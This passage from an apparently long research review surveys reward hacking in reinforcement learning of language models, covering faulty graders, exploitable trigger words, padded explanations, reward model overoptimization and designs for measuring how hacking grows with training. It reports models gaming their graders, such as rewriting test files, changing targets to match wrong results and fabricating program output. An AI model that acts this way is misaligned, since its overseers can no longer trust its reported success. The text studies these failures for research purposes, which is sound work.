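These results provide little evidence about the growth claim, because random errors hold the current false-positive rate constant by design. Every wrong attempt has the same chance of reward, so the model has no particular mistake to learn. Real graders tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. The leap-year tests start with J = 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, so the random-error theory predicts that correct programs will replace incorrect ones. But the every-fourth-year program earns the same reward as the correct one, so once the rejected programs have disappeared, J is zero and learning stops, leaving the hack share at whatever level it has reached.

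Rad and colleagues held error rates fixed and left rates that change with the model to future work. Plesner and colleagues write that their controlled noise does not model "persistent verifier blind spots". They also replaced the tests with judge models, whose errors are less random. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. They ran each judge only once and did not establish what the model had exploited, but the weaker judge reduced performance far more than moderate random noise had.

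### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random grading errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the model writes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract several decimal numbers, a task where every answer can be checked exactly. Training lasted 500 steps, with new problems at each step. The grader was exact except for one deliberate fault, which stayed the same throughout the run.

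One faulty grader rewarded near misses, such as answers within 10% of the correct one. Others rewarded any response containing a particular word, even if the answer was wrong. The table gives the percentage of new problems that the trained models solved in a single attempt.

| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
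| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rewards answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Rewards the word "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Rewards the word "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the grader accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, because the model learned to make errors small enough to pass the unchanged grading function. After that, almost every attempt earned reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy levelled off.

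The near-miss result does not show that the hack share rose. If nearly every attempt earned reward at the end, when OLMo3-7B was right 54% of the time, about 46% of its rewarded attempts were wrong. Egashira and colleagues don't report the share at the start, which could have been higher or lower. The "python" run gives clearer evidence of a rise. Both models began with about a fifth of their answers correct, and correct answers always earned reward, so at most about four in five rewarded attempts could have been wrong at the start. By the end, almost all rewarded attempts were wrong.

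The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned to use them differently. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began its response with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output.

To predict which habit would do harm, the researchers measured each trigger's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage, under the exact grader, of attempts that contain the trigger. It is positive if those attempts tend to be better than others at the same problem. They then trained separate models with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative one tended to disappear before the model learned to exploit them.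 For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but the first appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's attempts and the second in 5.9%. The model trained with "reason step by" ended with a true score of 0.02, while the one trained with "let me verify" ended at 0.89, close to clean training.

A further test shows why two graders with matching error rates on frozen samples may not be equivalent in training. The researchers halved the range of near misses the grader accepted, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This grader began with a lower false-positive rate because it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training against it produced worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. The one-sided range probably pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

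How reliably the grader rewards an exploit also matters. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it. When it applied 80% of the time, they learned the task much more slowly but did not fully collapse. Some systematic errors were hard to exploit even when they applied every time. For example, when the grader rewarded responses of a certain length, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3.

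The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, and largely held with two other RL algorithms. But it depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so that fault had no effect on it.

These experiments support the growth claim for at least one planted fault, since more training against an unchanged grader raised the hack share. They don't test the cost claim, because anyone who noticed the "python" rule could easily delete it. Switching to the exact grader on one training step in ten mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most of these runs the model kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning, so the faulty grader's false-positive rate rose to 1 even where accuracy recovered.

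### Measuring a grader before training

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurement that would predict the damage in advance. Their task uses access rules that allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the request contains personal data. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features that led to it. There are 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, few enough for a program to check them all. For each decision, the program finds every minimal sufficient reason, a set of features that settles the decision regardless of the others and would not if any feature were dropped.

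The exact reward is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its score was 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or about 0.55.

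The researchers then built seven kinds of degraded grader and tested them on prepared explanations of known quality. For each grader they calculated the selection error, which is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations of different true quality higher, with tied scores counting as half an error. They also recorded whether a grader was optimistic, scoring explanations above their true quality on average, or pessimistic.

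The table lists some of the graders. True quality was 0.731 before training and averaged 0.871 after 150 steps with the exact reward. Where two figures appear, they come from two runs.

| Grader | Selection error before training | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
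| Measures recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The sufficiency grader produced the clearest reward hacking. Citing irrelevant features never makes a set less sufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In the first run, the grader's score ended at 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The grader that checked only the decision failed instead by giving nearly every attempt full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no signal.

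A grader can also be badly wrong about absolute quality yet do little harm. One grader used an outdated version of the rules and scored explanations 0.31 too low on average by the end of one run. The model still reached a true quality of 0.875, because GRPO compares attempts with each other and this grader mostly ranked them correctly.

If true quality and the grader's verdict are both pass or fail, the definitions imply that selection error equals (1 − J)/2, where J is Youden's index. For the eight leap-year attempts, it is one third. Selection error therefore has the same weakness as Youden's index on a fixed sample. Egashira and colleagues' one-sided grader would have a lower selection error than the two-sided one on any sample containing near misses on both sides, yet it did more damage. Arunkumar and colleagues also consider the share of training steps that provide a signal, measured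 in a short pilot run. That share might explain why the one-sided grader did more damage, but nobody has checked. Arunkumar and colleagues' prepared explanations included padded ones, so the measurement covered the exploit the model later found. Without them, the sufficiency grader would have looked safer.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a second implementation, varying the model, the numerical precision and other settings. They define damage as the final true quality under the exact reward minus the final true quality under the degraded grader. In the first run, the sufficiency grader caused damage of about 0.20. Only 0.06 of this was an actual decline in true quality, and the rest was improvement that the model would have made under the exact reward.

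| Finding | Original runs | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|
| How far the sufficiency grader overstated final quality | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.24 |
| Damage from the sufficiency grader | 0.218 on average | 0.017 to 0.096 |
| Damage from the recall-only grader | 0.179 | 0.122 |
| Damage from optimistic graders relative to pessimistic ones, per unit of ranking error that reached training | 2.3 times | 3.2 times (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5) |

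The sufficiency grader did damage in all ten repeat comparisons, and in seven the damage was more than two standard errors above zero. Padding also recurred, and so did the broad pattern in which some graders caused hacking, some stopped providing a signal, some diluted the signal and some did no harm. The size of the damage did not replicate, and neither did the formula the researchers had fitted to predict it. They ruled out the size of the trained component and two kinds of numerical precision as explanations. Selection error may therefore help people choose between graders, but researchers cannot yet use it to predict how much damage a given grader will do.

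In one repeat, doubling RL training from 150 to 300 steps on a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, increased padding but produced no measurable damage (−0.011, with a standard error of 0.037). Starting from a more capable version of the same model did produce damage at 150 steps. This is slight evidence that, on this task, the model's initial ability mattered more than the length of training.

### What each reference grader can miss

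Both experiments relied on an exact reference grader, which is available for few real tasks. The alternatives can all measure a hack share, but each misses different things.

| Reference grader | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | Checks every attempt without error on the property it computes | Any property outside its definition |
| Larger held-out test suite | Works on ordinary programming tasks at low cost | Behaviour that neither suite tests |
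| Planted exploit | Identifies use of a known fault reliably | Every exploit that nobody planted |
| Human adjudication | Can catch failures that nobody anticipated | Rare hacks, and wrong work that looks right |

Even an exactly calculated score depends on what someone chose to measure. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, the one that had learned to pad got the highest F1 score of the six they compared, 0.779. It cited nearly every feature, which F1 favoured on those policies. The padding showed in its recall, the highest of the six at 0.965, while its precision of 0.702 was about the same as before RL (0.701). Proof checkers have a similar limit. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

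A larger test suite can expose many false positives. According to Gupta and Joshi, an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of Python problems, reduced measured success rates by up to 28.9%. But a larger suite can miss the same errors as the original if both come from the same idea of what to test. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) identifies tasks for software agents whose tests ignore side effects. It cites a report that one WorkArena grader would accept an agent that deleted unrelated records along with the right one. More tests of whether the right record was gone would not catch this. Larger suites can also wrongly reject programs. When people inspected programs that only an extended suite rejected, about half were not wrong.

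Different references can disagree about the same benchmark. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* describes two attempts to recheck published successes on AppWorld. One found the stored evidence consistent with all 220 successes it examined, after a correction to its own scoring. The other, which graded more often, reclassified 17 of 142 successes as failures. An experimenter who switched between such references partway through a compute experiment could easily mistake the effect of the switch for growth in hacking.

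Experimenters can count uses of planted exploits precisely because they know what to look for. Planted exploits are less useful for estimating how much hacking a real grader would permit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in judge models. The models being trained exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A 300-step run could therefore have missed some hacking that would have appeared in a longer run. Even if models used none of the planted exploits, they could still use others that were already in the grader.

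Human reviewers can recognize a kind of cheating that nobody thought to test for, but they can examine only a sample. If 1% of rewarded attempts are hacks, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of about 300 lowers that chance to 5%. Reviewers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on steps in mathematical reasoning.

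Some experimenters instead use a stronger judge model as the reference. This is cheaper than human review, but a model trained against one judge may learn tricks that also work on another. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the reference judge. In another, nine leading judge models made such similar mistakes that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

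A reference grader's error rate can also change as the model changes, even though the reference never gives reward. If training moves the model toward mistakes that both the grader and the reference accept, the measured share of hacks will rise too slowly or even fall. Experimenters can reduce this risk by running a reference grader that takes little compute on every attempt and having people review a random sample of rewarded attempts from each stage of training, including attempts the reference passed. They should also store the attempts with their action logs and environments, so that others can regrade the early and late stages when a better reference becomes available.

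## Telling inherited errors from learned exploits

A fixed grader and a trustworthy reference grader let researchers measure how hacking changes during training. To interpret a change, they also need a baseline for how much hacking would rise if training taught the model nothing new about the grader, because the model may have made the same mistakes before training.

### Training as a filter

Many RL methods penalize a model for moving away from the starting model, the version that existed before RL. The usual penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The policy that best trades reward against this penalty, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, is

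π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Here π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to task x, r is the reward, and ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With pass-or-fail rewards, the formula multiplies the weight of every accepted answer by the same factor, exp(1/β). Accepted answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely, but the ratio between the probabilities of any two accepted answers stays the same.

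Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers on some task are right, 5% are wrong but accepted, and 75% are rejected. A smaller β weakens the penalty and so strengthens the filter.

| | Right | Wrong but accepted (hack rate) | Rejected | Hack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 38% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 20% |
| β close to 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

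The hack rate rises fourfold by the last row, although the model has learned nothing that favours wrong answers over right ones. This filter is the null model for the growth claim because it gives the result to expect if the trained model only inherits the starting model's errors.

Filtering also has limits, so it can be ruled out as the full explanation for results that exceed them. On a given task, it can multiply an answer's frequency by at most 1 divided by the share of attempts the grader accepted at the start, which is 4 in the example. If the grader accepts every correct answer, filtering can't lower accuracy on any task. The collapse in accuracy that Egashira and colleagues produced with the trigger word "python" therefore involved something other than filtering.

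The first limit is loose on tasks that the model can't solve honestly. If one attempt in 10,000 earns reward, and does so through an exploit, filtering alone can raise the frequency of that exploit from 0.01% to nearly 100%. The hack share among rewarded attempts on that task is 100% throughout.

Pooling tasks can also raise the measured hack share when no task's own share has changed. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of attempts on an easy task, of which 5% are wrong, and 10% of attempts on a hard task, of which half are wrong. With equal numbers of attempts on each, the pooled hack share is 10%. Once filtering has removed all the rejected answers, the hard task supplies half of the accepted attempts instead of a ninth, and the pooled share rises to 27.5%. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calculates that this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 0.057 in its experiment.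 The paper therefore calculates a hack share for each task and averages them, and a test of the growth claim should do the same.

### Why real training departs from the filter

Developers often use a small KL penalty or none, and ordinary updates do not preserve the ratio between accepted answers. Even on a single task, plain policy-gradient training favours whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more common. If all the right attempts in the example gave one answer and all the accepted wrong ones gave another, the hack share would fall below 20% because the right answer was more common to begin with. It would rise if the wrong answer were more common.

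A larger departure comes from shared parameters. A model uses the same weights for every task, so an update on one task changes its answers to others. Imagine a model that sometimes answers "97" to any multiplication problem, and a grader that mistakenly accepts 97 on a fraction u of the problems. Let V be the model's average pass rate. Where the grader accepts 97, the update pushes that answer up in proportion to 1 − V, and where the grader rejects it, the update pushes it down in proportion to V. If the model gives the answer equally often everywhere and updates carry over equally between problems, the total push is proportional to

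u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

The wrong answer becomes more common while u is greater than V and less common once V exceeds u. A mistake that the grader accepts on half the problems could therefore become more common while the model passes 40% of the time, then less common once it passes 60%.

Li and colleagues derive a more general version, in which u is the share of the model's tendency to give the wrong answer that falls on problems where the grader accepts it. This version still covers only one of the ways problems affect each other. It correctly predicted the direction of their combined effect for 70% of the individual problems tested, compared with 53%, about chance, for a version close to the simple formula above.

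### Mistakes that many tasks share

Li and colleagues tested the effect of sharing on a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model has about 100,000 parameters and answers 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with a two-digit number. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one of the 99 wrong ones, so its false-positive rate over all possible answers stayed constant. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64.

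The starting model was right 44% of the time and had an average hack share of 0.128. After 400 training steps, the average hack share fell to 0.025 when every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the average hack share rose to 0.160, and accuracy was 84.0%. The drop was consistent across ten runs, but the rise was not. In the ten runs with a shared wrong answer, the hack share ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and the median, 0.11, was below the starting value.

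The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a large effect. The table shows the average change in hack share from the starting model.

| Learning rate | Every problem has its own accepted wrong answer | All 64 have the same one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

At every rate in the table, hacking ended higher when the problems shared a wrong answer than when they didn't, but the rate determined whether it ended above or below its starting value. With the shared wrong answer, the final reward was almost exactly 1 at each of the three higher rates. A developer watching only the reward would not have noticed that the hack share had barely moved in one case and risen by 0.87 in another.

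To check that shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the starting model and trained each copy on that problem alone. With separate copies, the number of problems that had the same accepted wrong answer made almost no difference. When all 64 problems had the same one, the copies' hack share fell by 0.090 and their accuracy reached 95.9%.

The main experiment was confounded because changing the grader also changed the starting model. Before RL, the researchers had trained the model on data that included some of the wrong answers the grader would later accept. In a second test, they kept the starting model fixed and changed only the grader. Shared parameters then suppressed the wrong answer even when the grader accepted it on half the problems. Amplification appeared only when the grader accepted it on all the problems and the learning rate was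 higher. The outcome therefore depends on where the model tends to make the mistake as well as on how widely the grader accepts it.

These results partly support both accounts. Editing a test file can earn reward on every task in a badly sandboxed environment, so it resembles the shared wrong answer, which training can amplify. The missing test for 1900 affects only the leap-year task, and training may well suppress mistakes of that kind. But an exploit that works everywhere may also need only one repair. Li and colleagues compared two patches to a grader that accepted both a shared wrong answer and a separate one for each problem. One patch removed the shared answer and the other removed all the separate ones. Each eliminated 64 errors, so an error count alone would not distinguish them, but removing the shared answer led to higher accuracy after training, by 8 percentage points at a learning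 rate of 0.001 and by 38 at 0.003. If real graders behave similarly, developers can reduce the work of hardening them by first repairing the faults that many tasks share.

A KL penalty is a poor substitute for such repairs. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, a strong penalty (β = 0.3) kept the hack share exactly where it started, as the null model predicts. Training without the penalty would have reduced hacking. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

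Nobody has yet tested this mechanism on a large language model. Li and colleagues hypothesize that it could explain why studies of reward hacking disagree, because some examine faults specific to one task and others examine exploits that work everywhere. Their model's mistakes were identical two-digit strings the researchers had inserted, whereas a language model can make the same kind of mistake in thousands of different wordings.

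### How common the exploit is at the start

Under the null model, exploits that are common before training will also be common among accepted answers afterwards. The formula from Moya and colleagues implies that hacking can reinforce itself, so real training can exaggerate the difference.

They illustrated this with a simulated policy that chose among 48 answers to each of eight prompts. The grader accepted two thirds of its choices at the start. When 10% of the initially accepted choices were hacks, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Reward increased in all three cases. The features of the rejected answers also affected the outcome. With the starting share of hacks fixed at 30%, changing only those features could make correctness fall early, late or not at all.

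Moya and colleagues then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to turn six digits into a 12-digit answer using a replacement rule. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the first ten wrong, so copying it earned reward. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

| | Before RL | After 20 rounds of RL |
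|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hack share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

If every task had the same mix of answers, filtering alone would have raised correctness to about 44%. Correctness instead fell almost to zero in all five runs, which is strong evidence that RL amplified the exploit. The researchers had already taught the model to copy hints, so the result is not evidence that RL discovered the exploit. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the exploit's starting frequency. A second mixture gave a similar result, but its hack share also started above one half, and Moya and colleagues caution that changing the mixture altered more than the frequency.

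A small number of labels was enough to prevent amplification here. When the researchers revealed the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and used those labels to adjust the updates, the model finished with 95.2% correct. This suggests that reward hacking is fixable when a few labels can expose the exploit and the task has exact labels.

A larger set of runs shows that how often a model hacks at the start of training can be a poor predictor of how soon hacking becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems that contained one of two loopholes. Across 325 runs, they recorded when hacks first made up at least half of the attempts. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that point. Even with the same starting model, the timing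 changed with the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

The timing was still fairly predictable. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, and it predicted the typical timing for the larger one under new settings with an average error of 11.3%. They used the simulator to choose a better order for the problems, which nearly doubled the length of training before hacking became dominant. Delaying hacking in this way lowers the hack rate at any given step without fixing the grader, so an experimenter comparing two graders should keep the order of problems and the other settings the same and repeat each run several times.

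### Hacking seeded by a few bad examples

A starting model can pick up an exploit from the supervised fine-tuning that often precedes RL. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for studying this. The model has to combine a set of numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. It can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the solution. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, and a separate check against the original problem serves as an exact reference grader.

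The researchers first applied RL directly to eight off-the-shelf models. Two learned to hack, and the other six improved at the arithmetic. They then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked. After RL, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B each hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Other models hacked less, and Llama3.1-8B's hack rate stayed near zero.

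Filtering cannot account for the two extreme cases, because their true success rate fell during RL. But the hacking did depend on the bad examples, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers removed the hacks from its fine-tuning data and ran the same RL, hacking stayed near zero and the true success rate reached about 78%. Khalifa and colleagues also varied the fraction of hacks in the fine-tuning data of three smaller models, keeping the total at 2,000 examples. The sharp rise in hacking came later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%, and in two of the three models hacking also levelled off at a lower rate.

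*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment, with hacks making up 10% of the demonstrations, and also found that RL on the test result quickly taught the model the exploit. Adding a second reward, learned by comparing the model's answers with the demonstrations, made the model nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward, with very little hacking.

Most of this evidence favours the fixable account, because cleaning the data once before RL prevented the worst hacking without any change to the grader. But the cleaning required an exact check of every example, which few real tasks allow. The two models that hacked without bad examples are better evidence for the structural account. One, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reached a hack rate of about 60% by changing the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote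 the test instead. The difference suggests that the examples taught a particular exploit as well as a general tendency to cheat, although the two models also differ in size.

Even the 60% result does not establish that RL created the exploit. In one published attempt, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct failed to reach the target of 57, ended up with 175, and changed the target to match. The model might occasionally have done the same before RL when it couldn't reach a target, so researchers have to check its behavior before training.

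### Sampling the model before training

Every experiment on the growth claim needs a control that measures the exploits already present in the starting model:

1. Sample the starting model on the training tasks, with the same prompts, tools and sampling settings as in RL.
2. Run the attempts through the same grader and keep only those it accepts.
3. Use the reference grader to find the wrong ones, and classify them by how they earned reward.
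4. Calculate the hack share for each task, and average over tasks to get the null model's prediction.
5. Repeat these steps with the trained model, and count the exploits that have become more common than filtering allows or that did not appear before.

The second step, counting only the untrained model's accepted attempts, is easy to forget. Most of the untrained model's attempts fail, so including them all would make inherited errors look new. Zhang, whose small models showed no growth in false positives, included this step and found that on 9 of 11 recurring errors, the untrained models' accepted attempts contained the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did.

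Experimenters should also sample the model from before supervised fine-tuning. In Countdown-Code, comparing the RL-trained model with only the fine-tuned one could show that RL had amplified test rewriting, but not that the behaviour came from o4-mini's examples. Sampling settings also matter, since the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most likely next word and on 85.0% when it sampled normally.

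The categories in the third step need to be defined in advance. Almost every attempt would count as new if attempts had to match word for word to share a category, and almost none would if all wrong code were a single category. A useful category describes a mechanism, such as changing the target or storing the expected answers.

| Change after training | Could filtering explain it? | Bearing on the two accounts |
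|---|---|---|
| The hack rate rises but the hack share on each task does not | Yes | Counts against the growth claim over the range tested |
| A known exploit takes a larger share of accepted attempts on the same tasks | No | Supports the growth claim, but developers could have found and repaired the fault before training |
| An exploit appears that a large sample of the starting model did not contain | Only on tasks where the starting model rarely earned reward | Supports the growth claim if filtering is ruled out, and makes hardening harder because an audit before training would miss the fault |

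The last row depends on what counts as a large sample. If the starting model uses an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, an experimenter who samples 250 tasks 16 times each, or 4,000 attempts, has a 67% chance of never seeing it. The runs by Deng and colleagues averaged about 59,000 attempts, so such an exploit would appear about six times even if training did nothing to encourage it. An experimenter who had missed it in the starting model would then wrongly report it as newly learned. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the experimenter would need to sample the starting model about 30,000 times.

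The problem is worse on hard tasks, where few attempts pass the grader. Zhang describes a task that the untrained model passed only 4 of 16 times, and none of the four passes was a false positive. That result is consistent with hacks making up as much as 60% of the model's passes on the task. Researchers can therefore get more from a fixed sampling budget by waiting until after training, then sampling the starting model mainly on tasks where an apparently new exploit appeared.

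Some exploits will be too rare to appear in a sample of any practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each of a limited set of queries is to produce a behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to forecast how often the behaviour will appear at a much larger scale. The forecast depends on the sampled queries being representative of later ones, which RL may undermine by changing the model. The paper also mentions optimizing for the behaviour directly. An experimenter could, for example, instruct the starting model to pass the tests by any means. If the model then rewrites the test file, it had the ability to do so before RL, but it might not have done so without the instruction. Experimenters should therefore count such exploits separately from those that appear in ordinary sampling.

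## Scaling training compute against an unchanged grader

Researchers can test the growth claim by training the same model for longer and longer against a faulty grader that nobody repairs, and checking whether the hack share keeps rising above the level that the starting model's errors would produce.

### The design

A full version of the experiment has six steps:

1. Freeze the grading function, the tasks and the software they run in.
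2. Train the starting model and save a copy at logarithmically spaced amounts of compute, such as 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 steps.
3. Train a matched arm from the same starting model on the same tasks, but let the reference grader pay the reward.
4. Repeat both arms with several random seeds.
5. For each saved copy, measure true success, the hack share on each task, and the number of distinct exploits in a sample of fixed size.
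6. Record the step at which each exploit first appears and the step at which it becomes common.

Deng and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, so updates shrank as each run went on. Under such a schedule, the hack share may level off simply because the model has almost stopped changing. The model saved at step 400 of a long run also differs from the final model of a 400-step run, because its learning rate has not fallen as far. A constant learning rate avoids both problems.

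The matched arm shows what the same training does when exploits never earn reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on programming problems, once with a loophole and once with the loophole closed, and repeated every experiment with ten seeds. Using fewer seeds can be misleading because runs with the same reward can differ widely. The two runs that Arunkumar and colleagues trained on their exact reward ended with true quality of 0.838 and 0.905. That difference is as large as the whole decline in true quality (0.064) in their clearest case of hacking.

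The reference grader supplies the reward in this arm, so unless it is exact, the experimenter needs a second reference that supplies no reward in either arm.

Exploits should be counted in a sample of fixed size, because a larger sample will turn up more of them even if the model hasn't changed. Experimenters should also record when an exploit first appears separately from when it takes over (its onset). When Wong and colleagues gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, hacking took over slightly later, though the difference was not statistically significant. The first hack came no later, so the extra time fell between it and the takeover. Runs in which hacking never takes over should stay in the results as "not by step 3,200". If the experimenter enters the final step as their onset, longer runs will seem to have later onsets.

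### Four possible curves

The table shows four ways the hack share could respond to more compute. Each has a natural reading and a plausible alternative.

| Hack share as compute rises | Account it favours | How the other account could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Fixable | The model stopped exploring before it found the remaining exploits |
| Continued growth, with new exploits | Structural | The exploits all come from a few faults that developers could repair together |
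| Sudden onset | Structural, because shorter runs gave no warning | A single exploit took over, and a single repair would remove it |
| Decline | Fixable | Honest solutions became easy, and harder tasks would bring the hacking back |

The height of a plateau also matters. A hack share that levels off at 95% counts against further growth only because it has almost no room left to rise. Since this experiment includes no repairs, even continued growth would establish only the growth claim and leave the cost claim open.

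### Optimizing against a fixed reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an early version of the experiment. The grader was a reward model, trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against a frozen proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

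They measured optimization by distance from the starting model, d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, followed one formula for RL and another for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one:

- RL: R = d(α − β log d)
- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both formulas the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For RL, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value about 2.7 times as far out, at exp(α/β). In RL without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. If that continued, a run whose gold score peaked at step 1,000 would return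 to its starting score by about step 2,700.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula is less reliable because it fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

This is good evidence that a frozen grader diverges increasingly from the truth, although the scores are continuous, so they don't give a hack share. The result also depends on how good the grader is. Proxies with more parameters or more training data led to higher gold scores, as we would expect if reward hacking is fixable.

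Later work extended these findings to other training methods and to the amount of data used to train the grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true reward a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the gain is at most

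σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true reward among responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If the grader is frozen, M is fixed, and beyond K = log(1 + 2pM) further optimization cannot raise the limit.

Raising the limit takes far more data. Doubling it requires quadrupling the logarithm of 2pM, so if 2pM is 1,000, it has to reach about a trillion. The derivation is weaker support for this than it looks, because it treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models generalize better than that to responses that were never compared. Even so, a curve of the same shape closely fitted the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, which used proxies of up to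 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Developers who rely on learned preference graders can therefore expect steeply diminishing returns from more data. The result doesn't apply to test suites, where one added test can remove a whole class of errors.

### Growth without new exploits

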